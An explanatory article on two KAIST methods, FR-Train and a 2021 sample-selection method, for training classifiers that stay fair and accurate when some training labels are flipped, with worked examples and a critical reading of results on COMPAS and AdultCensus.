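# The KAIST Data Intelligence Lab's methods for fair and robust training

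## Why fairness training can fail on corrupted data

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, such as loan applicants into those likely to repay and those likely to default. It learns from past cases, each with a recorded outcome called a label. Classifiers trained this way often treat groups of people unequally. For example, they may approve men more often than women, or wrongly flag Black defendants more often than white ones. Researchers have developed many training methods that reduce such gaps, but most assume the labels are correct. If some labels are wrong, whether by accident or through tampering, a fairness method can make a classifier much less accurate while its fairness score still looks perfect.

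The Data Intelligence Lab at KAIST, a research university in South Korea, developed two methods that address this problem. Whang, who leads the lab, previously worked at Google Research on the data infrastructure of TensorFlow Extended, a platform for running machine learning in production. The first method, *FR-Train* (Roh, Lee and colleagues, 2020), combines fairness training with a defence against bad labels that relies on a small set of trusted examples. According to KAIST (2021), Yuji Roh led this research as Whang's PhD student, together with Changho Suh at KAIST and Kangwook Lee at the University of Wisconsin-Madison. The four presented it at the machine learning conference ICML, following a 2019 manuscript called FR-GAN. They then published *Sample Selection for Fair and Robust Training* (Roh, Whang and colleagues, 2021), which needs no trusted examples and changes only which training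 examples the classifier sees.

### How to measure group fairness

Both methods aim at group fairness, which compares average outcomes between groups. Neither addresses individual fairness, which concerns whether similar people get similar results. A sensitive attribute z, such as sex or race, defines the groups. The true label is y, and the classifier's prediction is ŷ. Both are either 1 or 0, and a prediction of 1 counts as positive.

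Disparate impact (DI) is the lower group's rate of positive predictions divided by the higher group's:

$$\text{DI} = \frac{\min_z \Pr(\hat{y}=1 \mid z)}{\max_z \Pr(\hat{y}=1 \mid z)}$$

Demographic parity (DP) disparity uses the same rates but takes a difference. It is the largest gap between any group's rate and the rate for everyone:

$$\text{DP disparity} = \max_z \left| \Pr(\hat{y}=1 \mid z) - \Pr(\hat{y}=1) \right|$$

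Equalized odds (EO) disparity makes that comparison separately among people with the same true label:

$$\text{EO disparity} = \max_{z,y} \left| \Pr(\hat{y}=1 \mid z, y) - \Pr(\hat{y}=1 \mid y) \right|$$

A perfectly fair classifier has a DI of 1 and a disparity of 0, so fairness improves as DI rises toward 1 or disparity falls. The disparities are also smaller than the gap between the groups because they measure distance from the overall rate. If equal numbers of men and women apply to a lender, and it approves 80% of the men and 40% of the women, the overall approval rate is 60%. The groups are 0.4 apart, but the DP disparity is only 0.2. The DI is 0.5.

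Unlike the other two measures, equalized odds (EO) is satisfied by perfectly accurate decisions even when groups repay at different rates. Suppose 80% of the men and 40% of the women would repay, and the lender approves exactly those people. The EO disparity is 0, but DI is 0.5 because the lender approves women at half the rate of men. To raise DI, the lender would have to approve some people who will default or turn down some who would repay.

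### What counts as corruption

The corruption here is label flipping, where some training examples carry the wrong label, such as a 0 instead of a 1. Clerical mistakes and careless annotators flip labels more or less at random. An attacker who can change the training data will flip the labels that do the most damage.

In their 2021 experiments, Roh and colleagues corrupted the training data in two ways. In the first, they flipped the labels whose change reduced the model's accuracy most. In the second, they flipped labels within a single group, choosing the group whose corruption most reduced overall accuracy. They flipped 10% of the training labels in most tests and up to 20% in some, and always measured the results on separate clean data.

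"Robustness" in this work means staying accurate despite corrupted labels. Much of the machine learning literature instead uses the word to mean resistance to inputs that someone has altered after training, such as an image with a few carefully changed pixels. *To be Robust or to be Fair* reports a fairness problem with this second kind of robustness. An image classifier trained to withstand altered images recognised 67% of the automobiles in them but only 17% of the cats. The groups there are classes of object and the training labels are correct, so the result is only weak evidence about how flipped labels affect fairness in loan or court records.

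Research on bad labels and research on unfair models developed separately, in different communities and for different applications. In the 2021 tutorial *Machine Learning Robustness, Fairness, and their Convergence* at the data-mining conference KDD, Whang, Roh, Jae-Gil Lee and Hwanjun Song noted that robust training had mostly dealt with images and fair training with structured data (tables of records). But both try to repair flaws in the same training data, so one repair can interfere with the other.

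### Ten loan applicants

In 2020, Roh and colleagues illustrated the problem with ten loan applicants and a classifier that approves everyone above some threshold. An ordinary classifier picks the threshold that makes the fewest mistakes on the training labels, while a fair one picks the threshold that makes the fewest mistakes among those with a DI of 1. The researchers compared the two on clean labels and again after flipping the labels of two men.

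The arithmetic can be followed by hand with the line-up below, which ranks five men and five women by a single score, with the best on the left. The men ranked 3 and 6 have flipped labels. This is one of several orderings that produce the published figures.

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | M | W | M | M | W | M | W | W | M | W |
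| Would repay | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Corrupted record | yes | yes | **no** | yes | yes | **no** | no | no | no | no |

The four classifiers then come out as follows, with accuracy counted against the true outcomes.

| Training labels | Classifier | Approves | Accuracy | DI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Ordinary | top 6 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Clean | Fair | top 8 | 0.8 | 1 |
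| Corrupted | Ordinary | top 5 | 0.9 | 0.67 |
| Corrupted | Fair | top 2 | 0.6 | 1 |

With clean labels, the ordinary classifier approves four men and two women. To equalise the approval rates, the fair classifier also approves the next two women, both of whom will default. People may disagree about whether equal rates justify two more mistakes, but they can weigh one against the other.

With the corrupted labels, the ordinary classifier does almost as well as before. It rejects the man ranked 6 and gets everyone else right. Its DI improves from 0.5 to 0.67 because fewer men get loans. The fair classifier does far worse. On the corrupted labels, approving the top eight would count as four mistakes: the two women who default and the two men with false labels. Approving only the top two, one man and one woman, also gives equal rates and counts as just two mistakes. The fair classifier therefore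 approves only those two and rejects four people who would have repaid.

Roh and colleagues say that existing fairness techniques treat poisoned data as additional bias to correct. This is clearest with equalized odds. According to the corrupted record, the ordinary classifier that approves the top five has approved one of the three men listed as defaulters and none of the three women, so it appears lenient towards men. Measured against the true outcomes, it favours women, because it approved both women who would repay but only three of the four men. A fairness method that relies on the record would therefore try to correct a bias towards men when the actual bias is towards women.

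The lender might not notice the damage. On the corrupted record, the fair classifier that approves only two people is right in eight cases out of ten and has a DI of 1, the same figures the fair classifier had on clean data. In this example, no accuracy or fairness score computed from the record alone reveals the damage. This is a good argument for having some trusted labels, which FR-Train uses.

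The damage depends heavily on which labels are wrong. If the flips had instead made the women ranked 7 and 8 look like repayers, the fair classifier would have kept its threshold at eight and its accuracy at 0.8, and the ordinary classifier would have made two fewer correct decisions. The example also corrupts a fifth of a tiny dataset. It shows that fairness training can amplify label errors, but not how often it does so in practice.

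### Why not clean the data first?

Removing the bad labels and then applying a fairness method to the remaining data may well help, but there is reason to doubt that it solves the problem.

Cleaning the data requires guessing which labels are false. A common approach is to train a model and discard the examples it fits worst. Applied to the ten applicants, this would catch the man ranked 3, who is labeled "default" although people just above and below him repaid. It would miss the man ranked 6, because his false label is next to the real defaulters and the ordinary classifier fits it without error. The fairness method would then still train on his false label.

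Removing people from the data can also make a classifier look fairer than it is. Among all ten applicants, a classifier that approves everyone down to rank 5 approves three of the five men and two of the five women, for a DI of 0.67. Without the man ranked 3, it appears to approve two of four men and two of five women, which raises the DI to 0.8. A fairness method run on the cleaned data will therefore correct too little.

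Cleaning can also discard correct labels from the people fairness training is supposed to help, if their examples fit the model badly only because their group is small or hard to predict. Roh and colleagues tested several clean-first pipelines in 2021, and these usually did worse on both accuracy and fairness than a method that handled data corruption and unfairness together. They designed the joint method themselves, but their comparisons included more than one way of correcting bias after cleaning.

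### The two test datasets

Much of the evidence for both methods comes from two public datasets, COMPAS and AdultCensus. Accuracy figures on either dataset mean little unless they are compared with the accuracy of always predicting the same label.

COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica obtained scores and personal details through public records requests, matched them to jail and prison records, and published the resulting dataset. It has become perhaps the most widely used dataset in algorithmic fairness research, according to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019). Researchers who use it generally train their own classifier to predict who will reoffend within two years, rather than trying to reproduce the tool's scores.

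In 2021, Roh and colleagues used a version of the dataset with 5,278 defendants and took gender as the sensitive attribute. *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact* (Zafar, Valera and colleagues, 2016) describes a version of the same size that keeps only Black and white defendants from Broward County, Florida, of whom 2,795 did not reoffend and 2,483 did. The repository OpenML also hosts a 5,278-row version restricted to those two races, so Roh and colleagues very likely used the same selection of people.

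Always predicting "will not reoffend" is right 53% of the time on this dataset. Roh and colleagues held out a fifth of the data for testing, about 1,056 people, and in a random sample of that size the figure could easily be a percentage point or two higher or lower. Zafar and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a simple standard classifier, on uncorrupted labels and reached an accuracy of only 66.8%. Making ordinary use of the defendants' records therefore adds about 14 percentage points over ignoring them, and a classifier with an accuracy near 50% has learned nothing useful.

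The same logistic regression illustrates the scale of the fairness measures, though for race rather than gender. Zafar and colleagues found that it wrongly predicted reoffending for 35% of Black defendants who did not reoffend, compared with 17% of white defendants who did not reoffend. It missed 31% of Black reoffenders and 61% of white reoffenders. Given the group sizes, these rates imply that the classifier predicted reoffending for about 53% of Black defendants and 26% of white defendants. The resulting DP disparity is roughly 0.16, the EO disparity roughly 0.20 and the DI roughly 0.48.

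The DI figure needs careful interpretation because a "positive" prediction here is bad for the person who receives it. The fairness toolkit AIF360, whose preprocessing Roh and colleagues adopted in 2021, codes reoffending as 1 but marks 0 as the favourable outcome. Computing DI from predictions of *not* reoffending gives about 0.63 for the same classifier. Swapping the two outcomes changes neither of the disparities, so the disparities are easier to compare across papers.

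AdultCensus contains records from the US census, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Roh and colleagues used 43,131 records, again with gender as the sensitive attribute. The classes are much less balanced than in COMPAS. In the full public release of 48,842 people, about 76% earn $50,000 or less, and the share is probably similar in the smaller version. A classifier that predicts the lower income for everyone would be right about three times in four, and would score 0 on both disparities because it gives everyone the same prediction.

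## FR-Train: two adversaries and a clean reference set

FR-Train trains three networks together: a classifier and two discriminators. Each discriminator learns to tell two sources of data apart, while the classifier learns to make that harder. The fairness discriminator learns to identify a person's group from the classifier's prediction alone. The robustness discriminator learns to distinguish the training data from a clean validation set, a small set of examples with trusted labels.

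### One training step

In the lender example, the classifier scores each applicant in the training data from 0 to 1 on how likely they are to repay. FR-Train then computes three quantities.

The first, L1, is the ordinary prediction loss. It compares the scores with the recorded labels, including the false ones, so a classifier that minimised only L1 would be trained on the errors too.

L2 comes from the fairness discriminator, a network that receives an applicant's score and estimates the sensitive attribute z, here the applicant's sex. If its estimates are more accurate than they could be from the overall proportions of men and women alone, the scores carry information about sex, and L2 measures how much.

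L3 measures how well the robustness discriminator can tell whether an example came from the training data or the clean set. The discriminator receives each applicant's features, sex and a label, which is the classifier's prediction for applicants in the training data and the true label for those in the clean set. If both sets are drawn from the same population, the features alone should not reveal the source, but a mismatch between features and labels can. Suppose the classifier has learned from flipped labels to reject men with middling records. The clean set contains similar men who repaid, so a rejected man with a middling record probably comes from the training data.

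The classifier then changes its parameters to reduce

$$L_1 + \lambda_1 L_2 + \lambda_2 L_3$$

while each discriminator changes its own parameters to make its term larger. The user chooses the weights λ1 and λ2, which set how much fairness and robustness count against fitting the recorded labels.

FR-Train adds a robustness discriminator to an existing approach to fairness. *Responsible AI Challenges in End-to-end Machine Learning* (Whang, Tae and colleagues, 2021) likens FR-Train's fairness half to adversarial debiasing, an earlier method that trains a classifier against a fairness discriminator but has no defence against bad labels.

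### What the discriminators measure

Roh and colleagues gave this design a precise interpretation using mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable tells about another. If the mutual information between the group z and the prediction ŷ is 0, the two are independent, every group has the same rate of positive predictions, and DI is 1. Their Theorem 1 states that the best possible discriminator measures exactly this quantity:

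$$I(z;\hat{y}) = H(z) + \max_{D} \sum_{z} \Pr(z)\, \mathbb{E}\big[\log D_z(\hat{y}) \mid z\big]$$

H(z) is the entropy of z, the uncertainty about someone's group before the prediction is known. It is 1 bit for two groups of equal size, using base-2 logarithms. D_z(ŷ) is the probability that the discriminator assigns to group z after receiving ŷ, and these probabilities must add up to 1 across the groups. The maximised term is the negative of the usual cross-entropy loss, so training the discriminator to minimise that loss also maximises this term.

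The proof takes one value of ŷ at a time. Among people with that prediction, the discriminator's average score is the sum over groups of Pr(z | ŷ) log D_z(ŷ). Maximising this with a Lagrange multiplier for the constraint that the D_z(ŷ) add up to 1 makes the ratio Pr(z | ŷ) / D_z(ŷ) the same for every group. Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so the ratio must be 1, and the discriminator's best output is the true probability of each group given the prediction. Substituting this into the formula turns the second term into −H(z | ŷ), the negative of the uncertainty about z that remains once the prediction is known. The formula then equals H(z) − H(z | ŷ), which is the definition of the mutual information between z and ŷ.

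If equal numbers of men and women apply to the lender who approves 80% of men and 40% of women, every 100 applicants include 40 approved men, 20 approved women, 10 rejected men and 30 rejected women. The best discriminator therefore predicts a 2/3 chance that an approved applicant is a man and a 1/4 chance that a rejected applicant is a man. The remaining uncertainty is 0.918 bits for the approved 60% and 0.811 bits for the rejected 40%, or 0.875 bits on average. Subtracting that average from the initial 1 bit leaves mutual information of about 0.125 bits.

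The theorem applies to the best discriminator, and any other gives only a lower bound. In the lender's case, a discriminator that outputs 0.6 for approved applicants and 0.4 for rejected ones would yield an estimate of 0.088 bits. One that always outputs 0.5 would yield 0, which looks like perfect fairness although DI is still 0.5. A low L2 can therefore mean that the classifier is fair or that the discriminator is poor. *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* criticizes adversarial methods in general on this point, arguing that the data representations they produce may keep some bias because the result depends on how complex the adversary was. The problem is probably milder for FR-Train's fairness discriminator, which only has to learn from one number per person. The robustness discriminator has to learn from all the features at once, so it could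 fall further short of the best one.

Mutual information also differs from DI in that it depends on the size of the approval rates, not only their ratio. If the lender approves only 2% of men and 1% of women, DI is still 0.5, but the mutual information falls to about 0.0012 bits, a hundredth of what it was. With the same λ1, the penalty almost vanishes. *Mutual information, Fairness and Robustness*, a student project based on FR-Train, also found that low mutual information went with poor DI in extreme cases among randomly generated samples. A user with few positive predictions would need a larger λ1 and should check DI directly.

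### Why both terms cannot reach zero

Theorem 1 also covers the robustness discriminator, with the source of an example (training data or clean set) in place of the group and the whole example in place of the prediction. The best discriminator then measures how much information an example contains about its source. L3 corresponds to zero information only when training examples with predicted labels have the same distribution as clean examples with true labels.

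That creates a conflict whenever the true labels differ by group. Suppose 80% of the men and 40% of the women in the clean set repaid. If the robustness information is 0, the joint distribution of sex and prediction in the training data must match that of sex and true label in the clean set. The classifier must then approve 80% of men and 40% of women, so its predictions carry 0.125 bits of information about sex. If the fairness information is 0, the classifier approves men and women at the same rate, and the robustness discriminator can use the difference to distinguish its predictions from clean examples. With a common approval rate of 60%, sex and label alone provide about 0.03 bits of information about which source an example came from, when the discriminator receives equal numbers from each.

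So on such data, the result of FR-Train is a compromise determined by λ1 and λ2. The conflict is specific to equal approval rates. If the fairness goal is equalized odds, a classifier that predicts every true label correctly satisfies both terms. However, the fairness discriminator must then receive the label as well as the prediction, and that label may be wrong in corrupted training data.

A zero L3 would not always be desirable either. In COMPAS, defendants with similar records often have different outcomes. Suppose 67% of a group of similar defendants did not reoffend. Predicting "will not reoffend" for all of them is right 67% of the time, but it doesn't match the mixed outcomes in the clean set. To match them, the classifier would have to predict reoffending for a random third of the group, and its accuracy would fall to about 56%. L3 helps pull the classifier away from the corrupted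 labels, but a very large λ2 could do harm.

### Re-weighting the training examples

L3 counteracts the false labels, but L1 still rewards the classifier for fitting them. FR-Train therefore also uses the robustness discriminator to weight the training examples, so that examples that look clean count for more in L1. Among the ten loan applicants, this could catch even the false label of the man ranked 6, which looked normal next to the real defaulters, if the clean set contains people like him who repaid.

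The weights come from the robustness discriminator's predictions, so their quality depends on how accurate the discriminator is. Whang and colleagues note that the weights are not useful at first, and that the classifier uses them as the discriminator becomes accurate. A discriminator that has learned little could give low weights to correctly labeled applicants more or less at random.

According to the student project, FR-Train combines two approaches to robustness. Re-weighting reduces the influence of corrupted examples, while L3 trains a classifier that can cope with those that remain.

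### How FR-Train compared with other methods

FR-Train's developers trained classifiers on poisoned synthetic and real datasets and evaluated them on clean data. Whang and colleagues, two of whom also worked on FR-Train, report that only FR-Train achieved both high accuracy and high fairness, while each of the other methods did poorly on one or the other.

The experiments also showed that cleaning the data first and then applying an existing fairness method was ineffective. Whang and colleagues suggest this is because a technique designed only for fairness or only for robustness cannot easily tell poisoned data from bias, so it removes either all of the problematic data or none of it. "All or none" is probably too strong, since cleaning would catch one of the two false labels among the ten loan applicants. But the one it misses is enough to mislead the fairness method.

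### Is there almost no loss?

In their abstract, Roh and colleagues say that FR-Train shows "almost no decrease in fairness and accuracy" when the data are poisoned. A small decrease counts in FR-Train's favour only if the classifier was accurate to begin with. A classifier that approves everyone, for example, keeps a DI of 1 and the same accuracy on clean data when labels are flipped.

The adversarial design can also make the results unstable. The student project found that DI and accuracy fluctuated from one iteration to the next, and attributed this to competition between the classifier and the discriminators. If the swings are large, when training stops can affect the results as much as a small difference between methods. The project also noted that the robustness discriminator has no theoretical guarantee. Theorem 1 establishes what the best discriminator measures, but not that a classifier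 trained against it will be accurate.

### Where the clean set comes from

The quality of the clean set limits how well FR-Train can perform. Whang and colleagues suggest building one by crowdsourcing, with standard quality controls such as majority voting, in which several workers label each example and the most common label is used. Roh and colleagues built clean sets this way and released them as benchmark datasets.

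Voting works well against careless mistakes. If each worker is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right about 90% of the time and a majority of five about 94%. Voting doesn't correct errors that workers share. If most of them underestimate women's incomes, for example, the majority label will too, and FR-Train will use it as a clean reference. Workers also can't know some labels. Someone reading a defendant's record can judge whether reoffending seems likely, but can't observe whether it happened. For data like COMPAS, a better clean set would come from rechecking court and jail records, which costs more per person.

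The size of the clean set matters because the robustness discriminator learns from each group's clean examples. If the set contains 50 women, and about 40% of women truly repay, the observed repayment rate will typically be off by around 7 percentage points. With 200 women, the typical error is about 3.5 points. If the set is very small, a flexible discriminator can also memorise the examples and recognise them by their features alone, whatever their labels. L3 then stops being a useful guide for the classifier, which controls only the predicted labels. A smaller discriminator would reduce the risk of memorisation but loosen the lower bound.

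The clean set must also come from the same population as the training data. If a lender verifies only last month's applicants, or only those who live near head office, the discriminator can pick up differences unrelated to false labels. The re-weighting may then reduce the influence of correctly labeled applicants unlike those in the clean set, who could easily be members of a small group. Lenders that cannot build a representative set could instead use the 2021 method by Roh and colleagues, which selects from the training examples themselves.

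## Choosing training examples that are both clean and balanced

A 2021 method by Roh and colleagues reselects training examples in each epoch (one pass through the training data). It aims to leave out false labels while keeping the groups balanced. It combines the earlier techniques ITLM, which drops examples that look mislabeled, and FairBatch, which changes how often a classifier trains on each group.

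### Clean selection with ITLM

An example's loss measures how badly a model's output fits the recorded label. Shen and Sanghavi (2018), in *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization*, found that image classifiers trained on data with some false labels fit the correctly labeled images better than the mislabeled ones, especially early in training. This held with 40% of the labels wrong, whether the errors were random or systematic. A high loss therefore suggests that a label is false.

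ITLM (short for Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization) starts with a model trained on all n examples. It keeps the τn examples with the lowest loss, retrains on those, and repeats. Here τ is the clean ratio, the assumed share of correct labels. The goal is to solve

$$\min_{S:\,|S|=\lfloor \tau n\rfloor}\ \sum_{i\in S} \ell_\theta(d_i)$$

where S is the selected set and ℓ_θ(d_i) is the loss of example i under a model with parameters θ. Finding the best set and the best model together is intractable in general, so ITLM alternates between them.

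Shen and Sanghavi proved that in linear regression each round of ITLM at least halves the model's distance from the true parameters, apart from an error due to ordinary noise. The proof requires enough clean data, and ITLM must keep a smaller share of the data than is actually clean. The proof also uses squared loss, so it doesn't directly cover the logistic regression in the 2021 experiments.

### What clean selection did to fairness on COMPAS

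Roh and colleagues divided COMPAS into four sets by label and gender. The smallest set, with y = 1 and z = 1, very probably contains the women who reoffended. When they trained a logistic regression, this set also had the highest loss at every epoch. This is likely because women reoffend less often than men, so the model gives women low risk scores, including those who did reoffend.

ITLM treats those high losses as a sign of false labels, so it discards examples from the smallest set most often, leaving the model even fewer of them to learn from. With 10% of labels flipped, ITLM raised accuracy on COMPAS from 50.3% to 53.6%, but EO disparity also rose, from 0.123 to 0.145. Roh and colleagues report that as they flipped more labels, the accuracy gain grew and fairness worsened on both measures.

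The harm at 10% is small, however. The increase in EO disparity is roughly the size of the ordinary classifier's variation between runs (about 0.021), and DP disparity barely changed (0.093 to 0.094). ITLM can also improve fairness. It lowered EO disparity from 0.557 to 0.424 on synthetic data, and from 0.668 to 0.573 on COMPAS with labels flipped in a single group. The false labels probably caused much of the unfairness in those cases, so removing some of them helped.

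### Adjusting group shares with FairBatch

Classifiers usually learn from small random batches of training examples. In *FairBatch*, Roh, Lee and colleagues (2020) proposed adjusting each group's share of the batch as training goes on. If a lender's classifier makes more mistakes on women who repay than on men who repay, FairBatch draws more examples of women who repay in the next epoch.

In the notation of the 2021 method, λ with subscript y,z is group z's share of class y. When the goal is equalized odds, the update after each epoch is

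$$\lambda_{y,z} \leftarrow \lambda_{y,z} - \alpha\,\text{sign}\big(L_{y,z'} - L_{y,z}\big)$$

where L is a set's average loss, z′ is the other group and α is the step size. If group z has the higher loss, its share rises by α. Only the direction of the gap matters, not its size. The 2021 experiments used steps of 0.0001 to 0.001, so even at the largest step a share needs 100 epochs to go from 0.5 to 0.6.

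FairBatch has a convergence guarantee when it adjusts only one share, as when the lender cares only about applicants who would repay. Under mild conditions, each update moves the share closer to its best value by α, until it is within α of that value. For equalized odds and demographic parity, which involve two shares, FairBatch adjusts only the share with the largest gap, and the guarantee no longer applies.

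FairBatch worked well on uncorrupted data. On COMPAS, it matched an ordinary logistic regression's accuracy of 68.1% and cut DP disparity from 0.192 to 0.036. On AdultCensus, it cut DP disparity from 0.125 to 0.010 but lost about two percentage points of accuracy. False labels distort its results, though, because it uses them to measure each group's loss. On synthetic data with labels flipped in one group, Roh and colleagues found that FairBatch was only 52.6% accurate, compared with 60.0% for ordinary training.

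### The selection problem

The 2021 method adds the group shares to ITLM's selection as caps. Let p_i be 1 if the method keeps example i and 0 if not. The problem is then to

$$\min_{p} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_\theta(d_i)\,p_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \le \tau n, \qquad |S_{y,z}| \le \lambda_{y,z}\,|S_y|$$

S_y is the set of selected examples in class y, and S_{y,z} is the subset from group z. With a share of 0.5, for example, women may make up at most half of the selected repayers.

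Roh and colleagues chose caps over exact proportions because exact proportions may be impossible to meet, for instance when a set has no examples. But the shares within a class add up to 1, so the caps still force exact proportions. If neither men nor women may exceed half of the selected repayers, each must be exactly half. The objective is also odd if read literally, since keeping no examples gives the lowest possible total loss. The next step converts the problem to a standard form and changes both features.

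### From caps to a knapsack

The knapsack problem is to pack the most valuable set of items without exceeding a weight limit. A multidimensional knapsack has several limits, such as weight and volume. The 2021 method defines an example's value as the highest loss in the dataset minus the example's own loss. This gives low-loss examples the highest values and avoids rewarding an empty selection, which would minimize total loss.

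The caps become limits as follows. Start with the cap on one set, written as |S_{y,z}| − λ_{y,z}|S_y| ≤ 0, and add the total number of selected examples, |S|, to both sides. The left side is now a sum of positive weights, one per selected example:

| Example | Weight |
|---|---|
| In class y and group z | 2 − λ_{y,z} |
| In class y but another group | 1 − λ_{y,z} |
| In another class | 1 |

The right side should be |S|, which depends on the selection itself. Roh and colleagues put the constant τn there instead. The two are equal only if the method selects exactly τn examples. Otherwise the constraint is weaker than the original cap:

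$$|S_{y,z}| - \lambda_{y,z}|S_y| \le \tau n - |S|$$

In words, a group may exceed its share by as many examples as there are unfilled places.

Multidimensional knapsack problems are strongly NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves all of them efficiently, even when the numbers involved are small. Roh and colleagues therefore use a greedy algorithm, which sorts the examples from lowest to highest loss and keeps each one that fits within all the limits. Sorting takes most of the running time, which grows in proportion to n log n for n examples.

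The hardness result is for knapsack problems in general, and this one is easier. All examples in the same set have the same weights, so once the number to take from each set is fixed, the best choice is to take those with the lowest loss. With two classes and two groups, a program could check every combination of four counts, one per set. That would be much too slow to repeat in every epoch, so a quick approximate rule still makes sense.

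### The greedy rule on ten examples

Suppose one class has two groups, A and B, each with a share of 0.5, and there is room for six examples. Each group has a limit of 6. An example from A uses 1.5 of A's limit and 0.5 of B's, while an example from B uses 0.5 of A's limit and 1.5 of B's. The table lists ten examples from lowest to highest loss.

| Rank by loss | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
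|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group | A | A | A | B | A | A | B | B | B | B |
| ITLM keeps | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Greedy rule keeps | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| A's limit used so far | 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.5 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| B's limit used so far | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

ITLM keeps five examples from group A and one from group B. The greedy rule skips the A examples at ranks 5 and 6, because either would take A's limit to 6.5, and ends with three examples from each group.

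The result is very different if the order changes slightly so that the four lowest losses all belong to A. Those four examples use up A's limit of 6, and every B example would use another 0.5 of that limit, so none fits. The rule stops with four A examples and no B examples, although each group was supposed to get half. A can exceed its share by two because two of the six places are empty.

The balanced result in the table also depends on the small number of examples. After the first four examples, A's limit has 1 left, which is too little for another A but enough for two Bs. If each example is replaced with 100 copies and there is room for 600, the greedy rule keeps 366 examples from A and 102 from B, then stops. Group A makes up 78% of this selection, not much less than the 83% under ITLM. So on a dataset of realistic size, the rule as printed mostly stops early instead of restoring the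 balance.

That conclusion comes from the printed algorithm. Roh's implementation, released on GitHub as fair-robust-selection, may enforce the caps differently.

### Re-weighting and the rest of an epoch

The method corrects any remaining imbalance when it trains the classifier. It multiplies the loss of each example in a set by

$$\frac{\lambda_{y,z}\,|S_y|}{|S_{y,z}|}$$

which is the number of examples the set should have, divided by the number it does have. With 366 examples from A and 102 from B, each group should have 234. Each A example therefore gets a weight of about 0.64 and each B example about 2.29. The groups now count equally, but what the classifier learns about B still comes from only 102 examples, and a false label among them does 3.6 times as much damage as one in A. If the selection contains no B examples at all, the formula divides by zero.

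Training begins with 100 ordinary epochs so that the losses are informative enough to guide selection. After that, each epoch has three steps. First, the greedy rule selects examples using the current losses and shares. The classifier then trains on batches drawn from the selected examples in proportion to the weights. Finally, the FairBatch update compares the groups' losses on the selected examples and adjusts the shares.

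This last step may understate unfairness because the selection has already left out many examples that the classifier gets wrong. If the greedy rule drops most of the women who reoffended and keeps only those who were easy to predict, the average loss for this group will look low, and the group's share will not rise as much as it should.

Roh and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed. On synthetic data, removing the caps raised EO disparity only from 0.064 to 0.070, while removing the weights raised it to 0.233. This fits the reading above, in which re-weighting does most of the balancing. On COMPAS, however, both parts mattered, with EO disparity rising from 0.044 to 0.110 without the caps and to 0.152 without the weights. Perhaps stopping early helped there, or the code applies the caps more strictly than the printed rule does.

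### How it compared with FR-Train

Roh and colleagues compared the two methods using logistic regression, with five random seeds per result. FR-Train's clean validation set had 200 examples for the synthetic data and, going by the published split, about 384 for COMPAS. The table shows accuracy and EO disparity when 10% of the training labels are flipped to do the most harm.

| Method | Synthetic: accuracy | Synthetic: EO disparity | COMPAS: accuracy | COMPAS: EO disparity |
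|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logistic regression | 66.5% | 0.557 | 50.3% | 0.123 |
| ITLM | 71.6% | 0.424 | 53.6% | 0.145 |
| 2021 method | 72.7% | 0.064 | 52.1% | 0.044 |
| FR-Train, clean validation set | 72.2% | 0.078 | 62.0% | 0.074 |
| FR-Train, noisy set cleaned with ITLM | – | – | 53.1% | 0.087 |
| FR-Train, noisy validation set | – | – | 50.2% | 0.073 |

On synthetic data, the 2021 method matched FR-Train's accuracy without any trusted examples. Its EO disparity was lower by 0.014, which is not much larger than the variation between runs, but the difference in DP disparity was much clearer (0.006 against FR-Train's 0.057). When the researchers varied the share of flipped labels from 10% to 20%, the 2021 method was somewhat fairer but somewhat less accurate than FR-Train.

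Selecting for cleanness and balance together also did much better than cleaning first and correcting bias afterwards. On the synthetic data, running ITLM and then FairBatch left an EO disparity of 0.199, and running ITLM and then adding a fairness penalty left 0.172.

On AdultCensus, the 2021 method had an accuracy of 77.1% and an EO disparity of 0.029, compared with 77.9% and 0.061 for FR-Train. Both accuracies are close to what a model would get by always predicting the lower income, which is probably about 76%.

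Neither method was clearly faster. On the synthetic data, the 2021 method took 45 seconds and FR-Train took 91. On COMPAS, the 2021 method took 241 seconds and FR-Train took 230. Greedy selection accounted for most of the 2021 method's running time, while FR-Train has three networks to train.

### The problem with the COMPAS result

Roh and colleagues write in their abstract that their method's accuracy and fairness are better than or comparable to the state of the art on both synthetic and real data. That is hard to accept for COMPAS, where the method was ten percentage points less accurate than FR-Train.

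An accuracy of 52.1% is also no better than always predicting "will not reoffend", which is right about 53% of the time. The 2021 method reached 54.4% in the run aimed at demographic parity, but the test set is so small that the difference from 53% could be chance.

The low disparities are therefore weak evidence of fairness. A constant prediction scores a perfect 0 on both disparities, and a classifier that almost always predicts the same outcome will usually score well too. For example, if men are 80% of defendants and a classifier predicts reoffending for 3% of the men and none of the women, its DP disparity is only 0.024, which is about what the 2021 method achieved. Random guessing at the same rate for both groups would also give low disparities. We can't tell from the published figures which of these the classifier resembled, but a constant prediction, which needs no training, would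 have been about as accurate and perfectly fair by these measures.

Flipping 10% of the labels in the COMPAS data reduced the accuracy of an ordinary logistic regression from 68.1% to 50.3%. FR-Train recovered about two thirds of that loss. When the flips were all in one group, it was also more accurate than the 2021 method (61.1% against 54.5%) and had about the same EO disparity (0.081 against 0.084).

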